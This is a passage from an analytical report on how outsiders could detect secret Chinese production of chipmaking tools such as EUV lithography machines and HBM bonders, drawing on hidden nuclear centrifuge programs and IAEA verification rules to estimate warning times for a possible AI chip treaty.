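ASML is the only company that sells extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on chips. The United States has pressed the Netherlands since 2018 to keep these machines out of China, and ASML says it has never sold one to a customer there. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine.

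According to two people with knowledge of the project, the team finished the prototype in early 2025. It filled nearly an entire factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. In April 2025, when the prototype was already running, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop such technology.

Former ASML engineers built the machine by taking apart and copying their old employer's technology. One veteran received an identity card in a false name with his signing bonus. Inside the laboratory he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. The organisers treated the work as a matter of national security and told recruits that nobody outside could know what they were building, or even that they were there. Huawei, which coordinates the companies and institutes involved, keeps its teams apart. Some of its employees sleep on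 site during the working week, and those on sensitive tasks have limited phone access.

Despite the secrecy, the project depended on foreign parts. The team salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the final buyer. Two of Reuters' sources said it also used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports. Some of this trade is public, and Reuters found auction listings for older ASML equipment in China as late as October 2025. An analyst who followed the auctions could see that old machines were selling, but would have trouble telling whether a buyer was a factory that wanted to run one or a laboratory that wanted to dismantle it.

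A rare component can be more revealing, because its foreign supplier could hold evidence about a program whose own staff say nothing. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relays a Financial Times report that a Chinese deep-ultraviolet machine, an older type, contains lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML. Chinese makers of such machines also import many critical components from Japan, and late deliveries have limited their planned 2026 output to about five machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

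Much about China's EUV effort was public before Reuters described the prototype.

| Date | What outsiders could read or see | What they could not tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Satellite images of chip plants linked to Huawei | Which machines stood inside |
| March 2025 | Chinese media reports of a Huawei EUV machine on test in Dongguan | Whether the reports were true |
| March 2025 | A research paper on EUV light sources by a former ASML scientist | Whether he had any link to a complete machine |
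| March 2025 | A state institute's advertisement for lithography researchers | That the institute's work was already part of a prototype |
| May 2025 | Satellite images of three new plants in Shenzhen | Who ran each plant |
| 17 December 2025 | Reuters' account of the prototype | |

The reports from March 2025 were partly right. They placed the machine in Dongguan, a neighbouring city, and named Huawei as the company testing it. According to Asia Times, they also credited the optics to the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics. Reuters' sources later said the institute had made the breakthrough that got the prototype working. But AleksandarK's *China Develops Domestic EUV Tool, ASML Monopoly in Trouble* relayed a schedule that was far too early, with trial production in the third quarter of 2025 and mass manufacturing in 2026. As of August 2026, Tom's Hardware knew of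 no primary source confirming the claims. A monitor reading them in March 2025 had no good way to separate the accurate details from the rest.

In March 2025, the Changchun institute also openly advertised "uncapped" salaries and grants of up to 4 million yuan for lithography researchers with doctorates. A secret program still has to find specialists, and a research institute with an ordinary reason to hire can recruit them publicly without revealing the machine.

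Lin Nan, the former ASML scientist, published a great deal too. His team in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. In a March 2025 paper, the team reported converting 3.42 percent of a laser's energy into EUV light, while commercial use requires 5.5 percent. Asia Times found no public evidence that Lin had moved to Shenzhen or had any formal connection with Huawei's project. His work was good evidence that China was developing light sources, but these are only one part of a lithography machine.

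Satellite images showed new plants but did not settle who occupied them. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, had already mapped a network of companies tied to Huawei and published pictures of some of their plants. On 5 May 2025 the Financial Times compared images from 2022 and April 2025 to show three plants going up in Guanlan, on the edge of Shenzhen, as Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production* reported. The newspaper identified one as Huawei's own and linked the others to SiCarrier and the memory company SwaySure, according to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*. But sources told DigiTimes that the supposed Huawei plant probably belonged to SwaySure. None of these accounts places the prototype in any of the three plants.

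The prototype stayed secret for roughly nine to eleven months after the team finished it. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) relayed the news on 17 December 2025 and cited a China watcher who thought it might be a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. The Global Times, a newspaper close to the Chinese Communist Party, mocked Reuters' reliance on unnamed sources but did not deny that the laboratory existed. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that Chinese EUV tools were in development but gave no timetable.

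Other Chinese companies were publicly showing EUV technology by then. Langdao Silex, a start-up founded in 2024, exhibited a light source at an industry fair in Shanghai without switching it on, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Experts quoted in The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* suspect that such announcements are meant to attract funding and persuade Washington that export controls are pointless. A state can therefore hide its main project while smaller firms in the same field advertise theirs, which may be far less advanced.

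Outsiders still had some warning time despite the secrecy, because the machine was so far from useful. They learned of it at least two years before 2028, when the government wanted working chips from the prototype. People close to the project thought 2030 more realistic, and by late October 2026 nobody had reported a working chip.

### Why a bonder is easier to hide

A program to build bonders would be much smaller than one to build EUV lithography machines. ASML's most advanced EUV machines weigh 180 tons, are about as large as a school bus and cost around $250 million, some 130 times the estimated price of one of Hanmi's bonders. A thermocompression bonder is at most a few metres across and can stand in a clean room among other packaging machines. A toolmaker can assemble it in an ordinary workshop, so satellite images would show nothing distinctive.

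Fewer people would also know about it. Suppose that each person on a secret project has a one in 1,000 chance of telling an outsider about it in a given year, and that they act independently. The chance that at least one of them talks is

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

where *n* is the number of people. For 3,000 people, the number that Chinese media gave for Huawei's lithography effort, that is 95 percent a year. For 60 people, the upper estimate of Nuohe Jianwei's staff, it is 6 percent. The leak rate is invented, and engineers at the customer's plant would know about the bonders too, but a small team has a real advantage.

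Bonders also have many ordinary uses, such as attaching processors to boards and building flash memory and image sensors. EUV lithography machines have few uses apart from making advanced chips, so a secret one is suspicious anywhere, but a Chinese bonder in a packaging plant could be there to package phone chips. A monitor might know everything about the company that built the bonders and still not know how many went to HBM plants.

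Bonders also appear to go from prototype to production faster than EUV machines. ASML took nearly two decades to go from its first working EUV prototype to commercial chips. Naura's hybrid bonder passed its customer's trial and won orders within about six months, if the company's statements all describe the same machine, and SK hynix expected Hanmi's bonders about three months after ordering them. If a bonder stayed secret as long as the Shenzhen prototype did, the first machines could be in use before outsiders knew the tool existed.

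Total secrecy would be difficult in China now, because at least seven bonder makers have already appeared in the press. The government could still hide how many machines they sell and where those machines go.

### How outsiders found hidden centrifuges

Uranium centrifuges are a closer comparison than lithography. A gas centrifuge is a thin-walled cylinder that spins fast enough to separate the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction from the more common kind. Each machine is small, and a workshop can make the parts. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections of their nuclear material by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but Iraq, Iran and Libya secretly developed enrichment while they belonged to the treaty.

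| Program | Start | Public exposure | Delay | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Enrichment in about 1982, centrifuges in about 1987 | 1991 | 9 years, or 4 for centrifuges | Defeat in war, followed by a defector and compulsory inspections |
| Iran, Natanz | 1985 | August 2002 | 17 years | An exile group |
| Iran, Fordow | 2006 or 2007 | September 2009 | 2 to 3 years | Western intelligence, then a letter from Iran |
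| Libya | About 1997 | October to December 2003 | 6 years | A seized shipment and intelligence on its suppliers |

Iraq turned to secret enrichment after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. It worked mainly on a magnetic method and added centrifuges later. IAEA inspectors visited Iraq throughout the 1980s but checked only the material and sites that Iraq declared. They found the hidden program after the 1991 Gulf War, when the ceasefire terms let them go almost anywhere and a defector helped them figure out where to look. Iraq did not reveal the full extent of its centrifuge work until 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

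Iran kept its program secret the longest. Its officials eventually told the IAEA that Iran had decided in 1985 to pursue centrifuges and had obtained drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). In a letter of February 1987, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation told the prime minister that the work "should be treated fully confidentially". The IAEA did not receive a copy until November 2007.

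The program was small in its early years, and Iran obtained about 2,000 components and some subassemblies from abroad. From 1997 the work was concentrated at the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran, which had passed for a watch factory, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says* reported. In August 2002 an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, held a press conference describing the site at Natanz where Iran had decided to build large plants. This was seventeen years after Iran decided to enrich uranium, but no more than about five years after it decided to build at Natanz. Construction on that scale is much harder to hide than a workshop.

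Exposure did not lead to immediate inspection in Iran. The IAEA's director general planned to visit in October 2002 but arrived only on 21 February 2003, according to the IAEA (2003). By then Iran had installed more than 100 of about 1,000 centrifuge casings in a pilot plant and planned a commercial plant for more than 50,000 centrifuges, though it had not yet fed uranium into either. A six-month wait would be too long for a monitor of bonders, because the 22 machines that might stack all of CXMT's HBM in late 2026 would fit on a few lorries and could be moved before inspectors arrived.

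Inspectors learned more at Kalaye because uranium leaves particles behind. In March 2003 Iranian officials refused them access to one building and said nobody had the keys. When the inspectors took samples in August, they found that Iran had altered the premises considerably. The samples still contained enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. Iran had said it had tested no centrifuges with nuclear material, but in October it admitted to such tests between 1999 and 2002.

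A bonder that had stacked HBM for a year would leave traces of solder, copper and polymer film, materials that any packaging plant uses. Once the machines were gone, inspectors of a bonder plant would have to rely on records and witnesses.

The exile group was sometimes wrong. In July 2003 it named an industrial complex at Kolahdouz as an enrichment site. Inspectors visited three locations there in October and saw no work connected with enrichment, though they took samples. The Congressional Research Service described the exiles' record as mixed but thought their revelations had given the IAEA useful leverage. Without access to the sites, inspectors would have found it hard to tell a false tip from a true one.

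Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, came to light much sooner. Iran told the IAEA about it on 21 September 2009, and four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their intelligence services had been watching the site. Iran said it had decided to build the plant in 2007, but satellite images suggested that construction had resumed in 2006. The plant did not start enriching uranium until late 2011, about two years after it was disclosed.

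Purchases from foreign suppliers exposed Libya's secret nuclear program, because each one left other people with knowledge of it. From about 1997 Libya bought centrifuges and parts from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which American and British intelligence were watching. In October 2003 the authorities seized a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya aboard the ship *BBC China*, and in December Libya gave up the program.

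In each case the exposure came before the concealed centrifuges had enriched much uranium. By 2009 Iran had enriched far more at Natanz, which IAEA inspectors were monitoring. The pattern is encouraging for monitors, but the sample is biased because it excludes programs that remain hidden. North Korea is a counterexample. In November 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist a hall that no outsider had publicly identified, containing what it described as 2,000 working centrifuges. Monitors of bonders will probably get less warning than these cases suggest, since a centrifuge plant needs thousands of machines and a memory plant may need only a few dozen.

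### What the Additional Protocol requires

Iraq hid nuclear work from inspectors, which led the IAEA to ask for broader powers. The agency's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), the standard text for the extra commitments a country can accept, contains the clearest existing rule on declaring the manufacture of sensitive machines. A state that accepts it must declare every place that makes centrifuge rotor tubes or assembles centrifuges, and the scale of the work, even if the place has never held uranium.

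A bonder treaty could copy this rule and require each toolmaker to declare where it makes bonders and how many it builds. A rotor tube is a good item to regulate because it has an unusual shape and few other uses. The nearest equivalents in a bonder are the bond head and the motion stage. The treaty would have to define these parts so that it either covers both HBM bonders and those that attach processors to boards, or separates the two, perhaps by accuracy and die size. Any boundary would need regular revision. Under the protocol, the IAEA's board can amend the lists on expert advice, and the change takes effect four months later. A similar procedure could add hybrid bonders when HBM makers adopt them.

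The protocol's deadlines would be too slow for bonders. A state updates its manufacturing declarations by 15 May each year to cover the previous calendar year, so a workshop that started on 1 January 2027 would not have to be declared until 15 May 2028, more than 16 months later. If it built two bonders a month, it could have delivered 32 by then. Reports of nuclear equipment exports are due within 60 days of the end of each quarter, so the longest delay is about five months. Monthly declarations would suit bonders better.

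Inspectors also have limited access. They can visit a declared centrifuge workshop to resolve a question or an inconsistency, normally after 24 hours' notice, and may examine its production and shipping records. The protocol bars them from checking declarations mechanically or systematically. They can ask to visit an undeclared place, but only to take environmental samples, and they may look around and use other instruments only if the samples don't settle the question. Since a bonder leaves no telltale particles, a treaty on bonders would need to let inspectors enter an undeclared building and look at the machines.

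### Rights that would suit bonders

Published proposals for AI agreements include some other methods of verification. Koopmanschap and Barten favour supply-chain tracking, as do Scher and Thiergart. Wasil and colleagues list ten methods, including inspections of chip factories and reports from whistleblowers. These proposals mostly concern chips and the places that make or use them, so a treaty would have to extend them to toolmakers.

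Serial numbers would link a toolmaker's declarations to the machines in its customers' plants. The manufacturer would number each bonder and report its sale, and the owner would report when it was installed, moved or scrapped. American exporters already create this kind of register for some foreign tools, and this system would extend it to domestic ones. Inspectors could not find an undeclared machine from serial numbers alone, but the numbers would make a violation easier to prove. If inspectors found a bonder without a valid number, they would not need to estimate the plant's output to show a violation.

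Makers of bond heads, encoders and stages would provide an independent check if they reported how many they sold and to whom. Under the Additional Protocol, states already report the item, quantity and intended location of nuclear equipment exports, and the IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm. For bonders, domestic suppliers would also have to report, since Chinese machines may stop using foreign parts.

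Inspectors could then compare the parts a factory received with the machines it declared. Suppose that suppliers report selling it 60 bond heads in a year. Inspectors count 8 in the storeroom, and the records show that the factory sent 12 to customers as spares. If each bonder has one head and no heads were left over from the previous year, then

60 − 8 − 12 = 40

bonders should have left the factory. If the register lists only 30, the company has to explain the other ten. The same comparison would fail if a secret workshop bought its parts from an undeclared supplier.

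Visiting toolmakers would be more efficient than searching packaging plants. If one of a country's 40 packaging plants had undeclared bonders, inspectors who visited ten plants at random each year would have a 25 percent chance of visiting that plant in a given year and a 58 percent chance over three years. China has about seven publicly known bonder makers, and inspectors could visit all of them every year. A state could still put the work in a secret company, so inspectors would also need the right to follow up tips about unlisted sites.

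Those tips would have to come mostly from people. Wasil and colleagues class whistleblowing as a method that, unlike factory inspections, does not need the suspected government's permission. The people who told Reuters about the Shenzhen project asked for anonymity because the project was confidential. A treaty could give engineers a confidential way to contact the inspectorate and forbid governments to punish them. But the ban would be hard to enforce, since a government willing to break the treaty would probably also punish an employee who exposed it. Offers of asylum abroad would be more credible, though they would help only those who could leave. Kolahdouz also shows why inspectors should check a tip before anyone treats it as proof.

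### Objections from companies and governments

Toolmakers would object to giving outsiders access to their factories. Hanmi and Hanwha Semitech are already in court over bonder patents, and a competitor could learn a lot from a bond head or a heating profile. Customer lists are also valuable. The Additional Protocol handles this through managed access, which lets the state shield commercially sensitive information as long as inspectors can still do their job. The IAEA must also protect any secrets it learns. These rules could work for bonders, because an inspector can count machines and read serial numbers without seeing a bonding recipe. Checking production records is more intrusive, since they could reveal a company's suppliers, costs and sales.

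Chinese companies have a stronger reason to object, because American officials could use a list of bonder makers to impose sanctions. The United States put SiCarrier on its trade blacklist in December 2024, according to Tom's Hardware, and a company that expected the same would try to stay off any list. China would therefore be unlikely to accept full declarations unless the United States agreed not to use them for export controls, which Washington might consider too large a concession. The treaty would also have to bind foreign toolmakers such as Hanmi and Besi, or China could complain that it applied only to newcomers.

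A treaty's inspection rights bind only states that accept them. The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and Iran agreed to the text only on 10 November 2003, after its enrichment program had become public. It stopped applying the protocol in 2006, before it disclosed Fordow. A state that joins can also reject individual inspectors. If it says it cannot provide access to a declared workshop, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA in another way, which can delay verification.

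The nuclear precedent is weakest for the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. States without nuclear weapons that accept the Additional Protocol take on all of its measures. The five recognised nuclear powers, including these two, accept only the measures they consider useful and consistent with their treaty obligations. An AI agreement that copied this arrangement would let the United States and China select their own inspections. An agreement meant to limit hidden HBM production would have to demand more of them than the nuclear system does.

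The treaty would also need an inventory of bonders installed before it took effect, or a state could claim that any unregistered machine predated it. Each state would have to declare the maker, model and location of its existing bonders, and inspectors would check a sample. Public records collected before the treaty would help them check whether the declarations were complete. If Naura had reported batch orders for hybrid bonders and China's first declaration listed none, inspectors could ask where the machines had gone.

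## How much warning the signs give together

A monitor has only public signs to work with, because no treaty gives inspectors the right to count Chinese bonders. Each sign is weak or late, but a monitor might still learn enough in time to act by combining them. The table lists the main signs by the date of the event, which is often long before it was reported.

| Date of event | Sign | Stage of toolmaking it marks | Publication lag | Would it survive concealment? |
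|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Big Fund III raises 344 billion yuan | Decision and funding, for chip equipment in general | Days | Partly: the state could use unannounced budgets |
| June 2024 | CXMT's parent signs a land contract for a packaging plant in Shanghai | None by itself | Months at most | Yes: satellites photograph the site |
| April 2025 | Nuohe Jianwei registers as a company | Development | 18 months | No |
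| September 2025 | Piotech's board approves a state fund's investment in its bonder subsidiary | Customer verification, for some products | 1 day | No |
| October 2025 | China's imports of chipmaking equipment fall to $4.6 billion | None by itself | 3 to 8 weeks | Yes: exporting countries publish the same trade |
| January to March 2026 | A customer accepts Naura's hybrid bonder | End of customer verification | Up to 12 weeks | No |
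| January to June 2026 | Naura wins batch orders for hybrid bonders | First or repeat orders | 2 to 8 months | No |
| April 2026 | Keerxun applies for a patent on a thermocompression bonder | Development | 32 days, but normally 18 months | No |
| By October 2026 | CXMT makes HBM3E in small quantities | Installed capacity, on bonders of unknown origin | Unknown | Partly: buyers can cut open the chips |
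| End of 2026 | CXMT's Shanghai packaging plant is due to open | Installed capacity, on bonders of unknown origin | Days, for the building | Yes for the building, no for the machines |

Land, buildings and foreign trade would stay visible even if the government ordered companies to keep quiet, but these signs don't show who made the bonders. The best evidence that a Chinese bonder works comes from Naura, which could have kept it private. The table has no job advertisements because no dated one from a Chinese bonder maker seems to be public.

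A company's first appearance in the news is also a poor guide to the age of its program, as Piotech's subsidiary and Nuohe Jianwei showed.

### Warning time and response time

A monitor can work out the warning time from four quantities:

warning time = start of unmonitored capacity − date of the event − publication lag − time to be believed.

Suppose a toolmaker wins an order on 1 March, the news comes out on 1 May, analysts accept it on 1 July and the machines start work on 1 September. The monitor then has two months of warning, counted from when analysts accept the news to when the machines start work. A negative number means that the machines were running before anyone had good reason to believe they existed.

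The time to be believed is the hardest of the four to estimate. Chinese media reported a Huawei lithography machine on test in March 2025, but outsiders had no solid account until Reuters published one nine months later. Official bodies can take far longer. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 countries had both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force that year, and the IAEA was still evaluating whether 61 of them had undeclared nuclear activities. A bonder monitor should need less time than the IAEA, because it is easier to establish that a country is hiding something than that it is hiding nothing.

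A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. The American controls of 2024 give a rough idea of how long one government takes. In August 2024 Tom's Hardware referred to its report from earlier that year that CXMT was buying tools for HBM, some from American firms with export licences. The US restrictions on HBM took effect on 2 December, at most eleven months after that report. The rule also had other causes. An international body would probably move more slowly unless its members had agreed on a response in advance.

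The next table compares two cases. In the favourable case, Naura's hybrid bonder passes its trial at the start of January 2026, the earliest date that fits the company's statements, and Chinese plants begin to use hybrid bonders for HBM in January 2029. In the unfavourable case, a memory maker that has already accepted a domestic thermocompression bonder places a private repeat order.

| Months | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
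|---|---|---|
| From the event to the start of capacity | 36 (assumed) | 4 (3 for delivery, reported for Hanmi's June order; 1 for installation, assumed) |
| Publication lag | 3 (reported, as an upper limit) | 5 (assumed, within the range reported for Naura's orders) |
| Time to be believed | 5 (assumed: Naura's August report convinces the monitor) | 9 (assumed, from the lithography case) |
| Warning time | 36 − 3 − 5 = 28 | 4 − 5 − 9 = −10 |
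| Response time | 11 (from reported dates) | 11 (from reported dates) |
| Time to spare | 17 | −21 |

The favourable case depends heavily on the 2029 date, which comes from the schedule ZDNet Korea reported for Hanmi's hybrid bonder. A Chinese memory maker might be willing to use an immature machine earlier. If it started in January 2028, the monitor would have 16 months of warning, five more than it needs. A January 2027 start would leave only four months, which is too few.

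In the unfavourable case, even a monitor who believed the news at once would be a month late. A thermocompression bonder can go straight into a plant that makes today's HBM, so only delivery and installation delay its use.

A new supplier can also grow quickly once its machine works. Hanwha Semitech officially delivered a thermocompression bonder to customers in March 2025 and sold more than 90 billion won of them that year, according to The Korea Herald. At Hanmi's estimated price of 3 billion won per machine, that is about 30 machines. Stacking all of CXMT's HBM in late 2026 might take only 22. Hanwha belongs to a large industrial group, so a Chinese start-up might need longer.

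A monitor might not care about the first few stacks. The IAEA handles the same problem in nuclear inspections by setting a "significant quantity" of material, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb. The right threshold depends on the state's skill. A table in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, from the American nuclear nonproliferation research group NPEC, includes an estimate that a technically advanced state needs 3 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium for a 20-kiloton weapon and a less capable one needs 6 kilograms.

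Suppose the HBM threshold were 800,000 stacks, enough for 100,000 AI processors at eight stacks each. Ten bonders, each working at the assumed middle speed of 400 dies an hour, would take almost four months to reach it, and 22 would take less than two. This extra time would not make the unfavourable case favourable.

The IAEA also sets a limit on how long a diversion of nuclear material may go undetected, which it bases on how quickly a state could turn the material into part of a weapon. The same reasoning suggests that a bonder inspectorate would have to find an undeclared order within about four months. With monthly declarations and one month to check them, the unfavourable case would give

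4 − 1 − 1 = 2 months

of warning. Two months is too short to negotiate a response but might be long enough to carry out one that the parties had already agreed. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommends building a limited verification system early, with legal powers that let governments close its gaps quickly once they want to.

### The record of forecasts

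The date when unmonitored capacity starts is usually a forecast, so any error in it carries over into the estimated warning time. Forecasts about Chinese HBM have often been wrong.

| Date | Claim or forecast | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | CXMT is mass-producing HBM2, two years early | No Chinese company makes HBM in volume |
| October 2025 | CXMT will reach full production of HBM3 in 2026 and finish developing HBM3E in 2027 | No public account confirms HBM3 mass production; HBM3E is in risk production |
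| November 2025 | CXMT aims to mass-produce HBM3 in the first half of 2026 | CXMT missed the target |
| Spring 2026 | CXMT is unlikely to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026 | Nothing public contradicts this |

The claim about HBM2 was still being repeated nine months after it first appeared. In May 2025, TrendForce relayed an EE Times China report that HBM2 mass production had begun in late 2024.

The October 2025 forecast comes from 聯合新聞網's *長鑫高頻寬記憶體 2026年量產* (2025), which relayed a Chinese trade outlet's report that CXMT's yields were close to Samsung's. That was much more optimistic than the 20 to 30 percent yields that Reuters reported for HBM3E a year later, though the two reports cover different generations of memory.

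ZDNet Korea's *中 CXMT, 韓 HBM3 추격 나서...내년 'MR-MUF' 방식 양산* (2025) was more cautious. An industry source warned that CXMT's schedule had slipped repeatedly. Choe Jeong-dong of TechInsights doubted that the company could get HBM3 yields above 40 percent by mid-2026 and expected mass production around the end of that year. Even that forecast may have been too optimistic, since *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that CXMT was still testing HBM3 after the Shanghai trade fair in March and had ordered only enough supplies for samples.

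Other forecasts predicted progress later than it happened. CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E by October 2026, although the forecast a year earlier had development continuing into 2027. The ASML chief executive's forecast about Chinese lithography was also too late, and the Shenzhen prototype was already running when he made it.

In these examples, volume production came later than people expected, and working samples or prototypes came sooner. Companies have reasons to announce production early, and engineers seldom publicise an unfinished machine. These are only a handful of forecasts, though, and the press may remember the worst ones.

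A one-year error would change the warning time in the favourable case from 28 months to 16 or 40, both longer than the response time. The unfavourable case doesn't depend on a long-range forecast, so better forecasting would not improve it.

### Why a lawful industry looks like a planned breach

So far the question has been when a monitor could conclude that Chinese bonders work. A treaty inspectorate would also have to judge whether the machines were part of a breach. Suppose an agreement required each state to declare all its bonders. A state that intended to comply and one that intended to cheat would both fund toolmakers, file patents, hire engineers, exhibit machines and place orders.

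China has strong lawful reasons to build its own chip-packaging equipment. Export controls put pressure on it to do so, and its toolmakers can reuse skills they already have. 박's *中 반도체 장비사, 전공정 넘어 후공정까지 국산화 속도* (2026) describes Naura, AMEC and the polishing specialist Hwatsing adapting their wafer-processing technology for bonding, cutting and thinning.

Chipmakers are also replacing foreign tools in steps unrelated to HBM. YMTC wants at least 60 percent, and ideally 70 percent, of the equipment in a planned fourth factory to be Chinese, according to Reuters' *China's top flash memory chipmaker targets more homegrown tools for new factory*. It has placed no formal orders yet, and most of the extra domestic purchases would be for cleaning, polishing and etching.

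Bayes' rule shows how little such signs should change a monitor's opinion. In its odds form, the rule is

odds of a breach after the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the sign is with a breach than without one. Suppose that the monitor starts with a 10 percent chance of a breach, or odds of 1 to 9. A new state investment in a bonder maker might have a probability of 96 percent under a breach and 80 percent without one, a ratio of 1.2. The chance of a breach then rises to

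1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 9) ≈ 12 percent.

With a sign eight times as likely under a breach, it rises to

8 ÷ (8 + 9) ≈ 47 percent.

Even then, the monitor should think a breach slightly less likely than not. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the chance to 88 percent.

To reach a ratio of eight, a monitor needs an observation that a compliant state would rarely produce. One candidate is more HBM than the declared bonders could have stacked. Suppose that a state declares 20 bonders and inspectors have measured their speed at 400 dies an hour. With 600 running hours a month, a packaging yield of 70 percent and eight dies per stack, the machines can make

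20 × 400 × 600 × 0.70 ÷ 8 = 420,000 stacks a month.

If the processors going on sale each month contain 600,000 domestic stacks, the declared machines could have made them only with a perfect yield. At the measured yield, the machines would produce about 511,000 a month running day and night.

The excess could still have an innocent explanation, such as the plant selling stacks it made in earlier months or analysts mistaking smuggled foreign memory for domestic memory. If the monitor judged that such an excess had a 40 percent chance of appearing under a breach and a 5 percent chance otherwise (both figures are invented), the likelihood ratio would be eight. Without a measured bonder speed, the ratio would be much lower, because bonders running at about 570 dies an hour could have made all the stacks.

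An inspector who found a bonder without a valid serial number would have similar or better evidence. So would one who found that a toolmaker had used more bond heads than its declared machines required, if the parts records were reliable. All of these observations must be compared with a declaration, and no state has to make one today.

### Several reports from one source

A monitor can multiply likelihood ratios only for signs that are independent of each other. News of CXMT's HBM3E production came from The Information, an American technology publication that cited two unnamed people. Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* and Tom's Hardware relayed that report. Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs* carried an Indian news agency's version of a Korea Herald article about the same report.

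Suppose a monitor thought there was a 10 percent chance that CXMT had started production, and then saw news of it that was twice as likely to appear if CXMT had started as if it had not. If the monitor counted The Information, Reuters, Tom's Hardware, The Korea Herald and Asianet Newsable as five independent reports, the likelihood ratio would be 2⁵ = 32 and the probability would rise to 78 percent. It would rise only to 18 percent if the monitor counted them as one report.

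Reuters later published its own details, including the yields and the delivery schedule, from two people familiar with the matter. They may be the same people who spoke to The Information, so the Reuters report adds some weight, but less than a fully independent report would. The Asianet Newsable article quotes an analyst who calls CXMT's HBM capability "unproven at scale", which is an opinion about the news, not a new observation of the factory.

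Naura's hybrid bonder raises the same problem, because the trade fair announcement, the half-year report and the October press coverage all rely on Naura's own statements. Signs from separate sources can also be related. A company that raises money for a bonder will probably hire engineers, file patents and exhibit the machine. Once a monitor knows about the money, the other signs are likely whether or not the state plans a breach, so they add little warning.

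### Grading the signs

The IAEA sorts signs of this kind using its Physical Model, a reference work on the nuclear fuel cycle that lists the equipment, materials and techniques associated with each process. Agency staff and consultants grade each indicator as strong, medium or weak according to how specific it is to that process (Reed and Feldman, 2021, *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value to the IAEA*). The grades reflect expert judgement rather than measured frequencies.

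Reed and Feldman suggest recording more than an indicator's specificity, because some indicators are specific to a process but not necessary for it. Engineers can reach the same result another way. For example, a centrifuge maker can build rotors from either maraging steel or carbon fibre, so the absence of one material proves little. The absence of hybrid bonders also proves little, since a country can stack HBM with thermocompression machines.

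Other indicators are not specific to one process but always deserve attention. An inspector would want to know about uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, even though it has other uses in the fuel cycle. The nearest equivalent for HBM might be a large shipment of DRAM dies with through-silicon vias, which shows that somebody intends to stack memory but not whose bonders they will use.

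Reed and Feldman also propose organising the Physical Model by phase of operation. A machine that winds carbon fibre into rotors would be in a workshop, not on the floor of an enrichment plant. Likewise, inspectors should look at toolmakers for the tools that make bond heads, and at packaging plants for finished bonders.

The following sketch applies the method to bonders and grades each indicator for two conclusions. "Weak" means a likelihood ratio below 2, "medium" means 2 to 8, and "strong" means 8 or more. The grades are estimates that a monitor would have to revise as evidence came in.

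| Indicator | Phase | As a sign that domestic bonders stack HBM | As a sign of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new state fund for chip equipment | Before production | Weak | Weak |
| Several patents from one team on placing and pressing dies | Before production | Medium | Weak |
| A rise in imports under the broad code for assembly machines | Any | Weak | Weak |
| A die-to-wafer bonder at a trade fair | Before production | Medium | Weak |
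| A memory maker's award notice for a domestic thermocompression bonder | Before production | Strong | Weak |
| A repeat order from an HBM plant | Production | Strong | Weak |
| HBM output above what declared bonders can make | Production | Medium | Strong |
| A bonder without a valid serial number in an HBM plant | Production | Medium | Strong |

Repeat orders are weak evidence of a breach because a compliant state would place them too. Output above the declared limit is only medium evidence of domestically built bonders because the extra output could come from undeclared imported machines.

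The Physical Model also helps analysts choose search terms. Reed and Feldman recommend adding translations, since the usual word for a nuclear reactor in some languages is closer to "pile". A list for bonders would similarly need to include the Chinese term 键合 ("bonding") alongside "wire bonding".

### Whether an open industry can surprise anyone

Some observers would regard this caution as excessive, since China's bonder makers sell shares, attend fairs and advertise their machines, and an industry takes years to build. EMSNow's *China's Chips Manhattan Project And The Semiconductor Skills Race* similarly treats the Shenzhen lithography prototype as the result of slowly accumulated skills, not a sudden surprise. Scher and Thiergart judge that secretly building a whole chip supply chain would be very difficult and that international rules with whistleblower programs may be enough to detect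 one.

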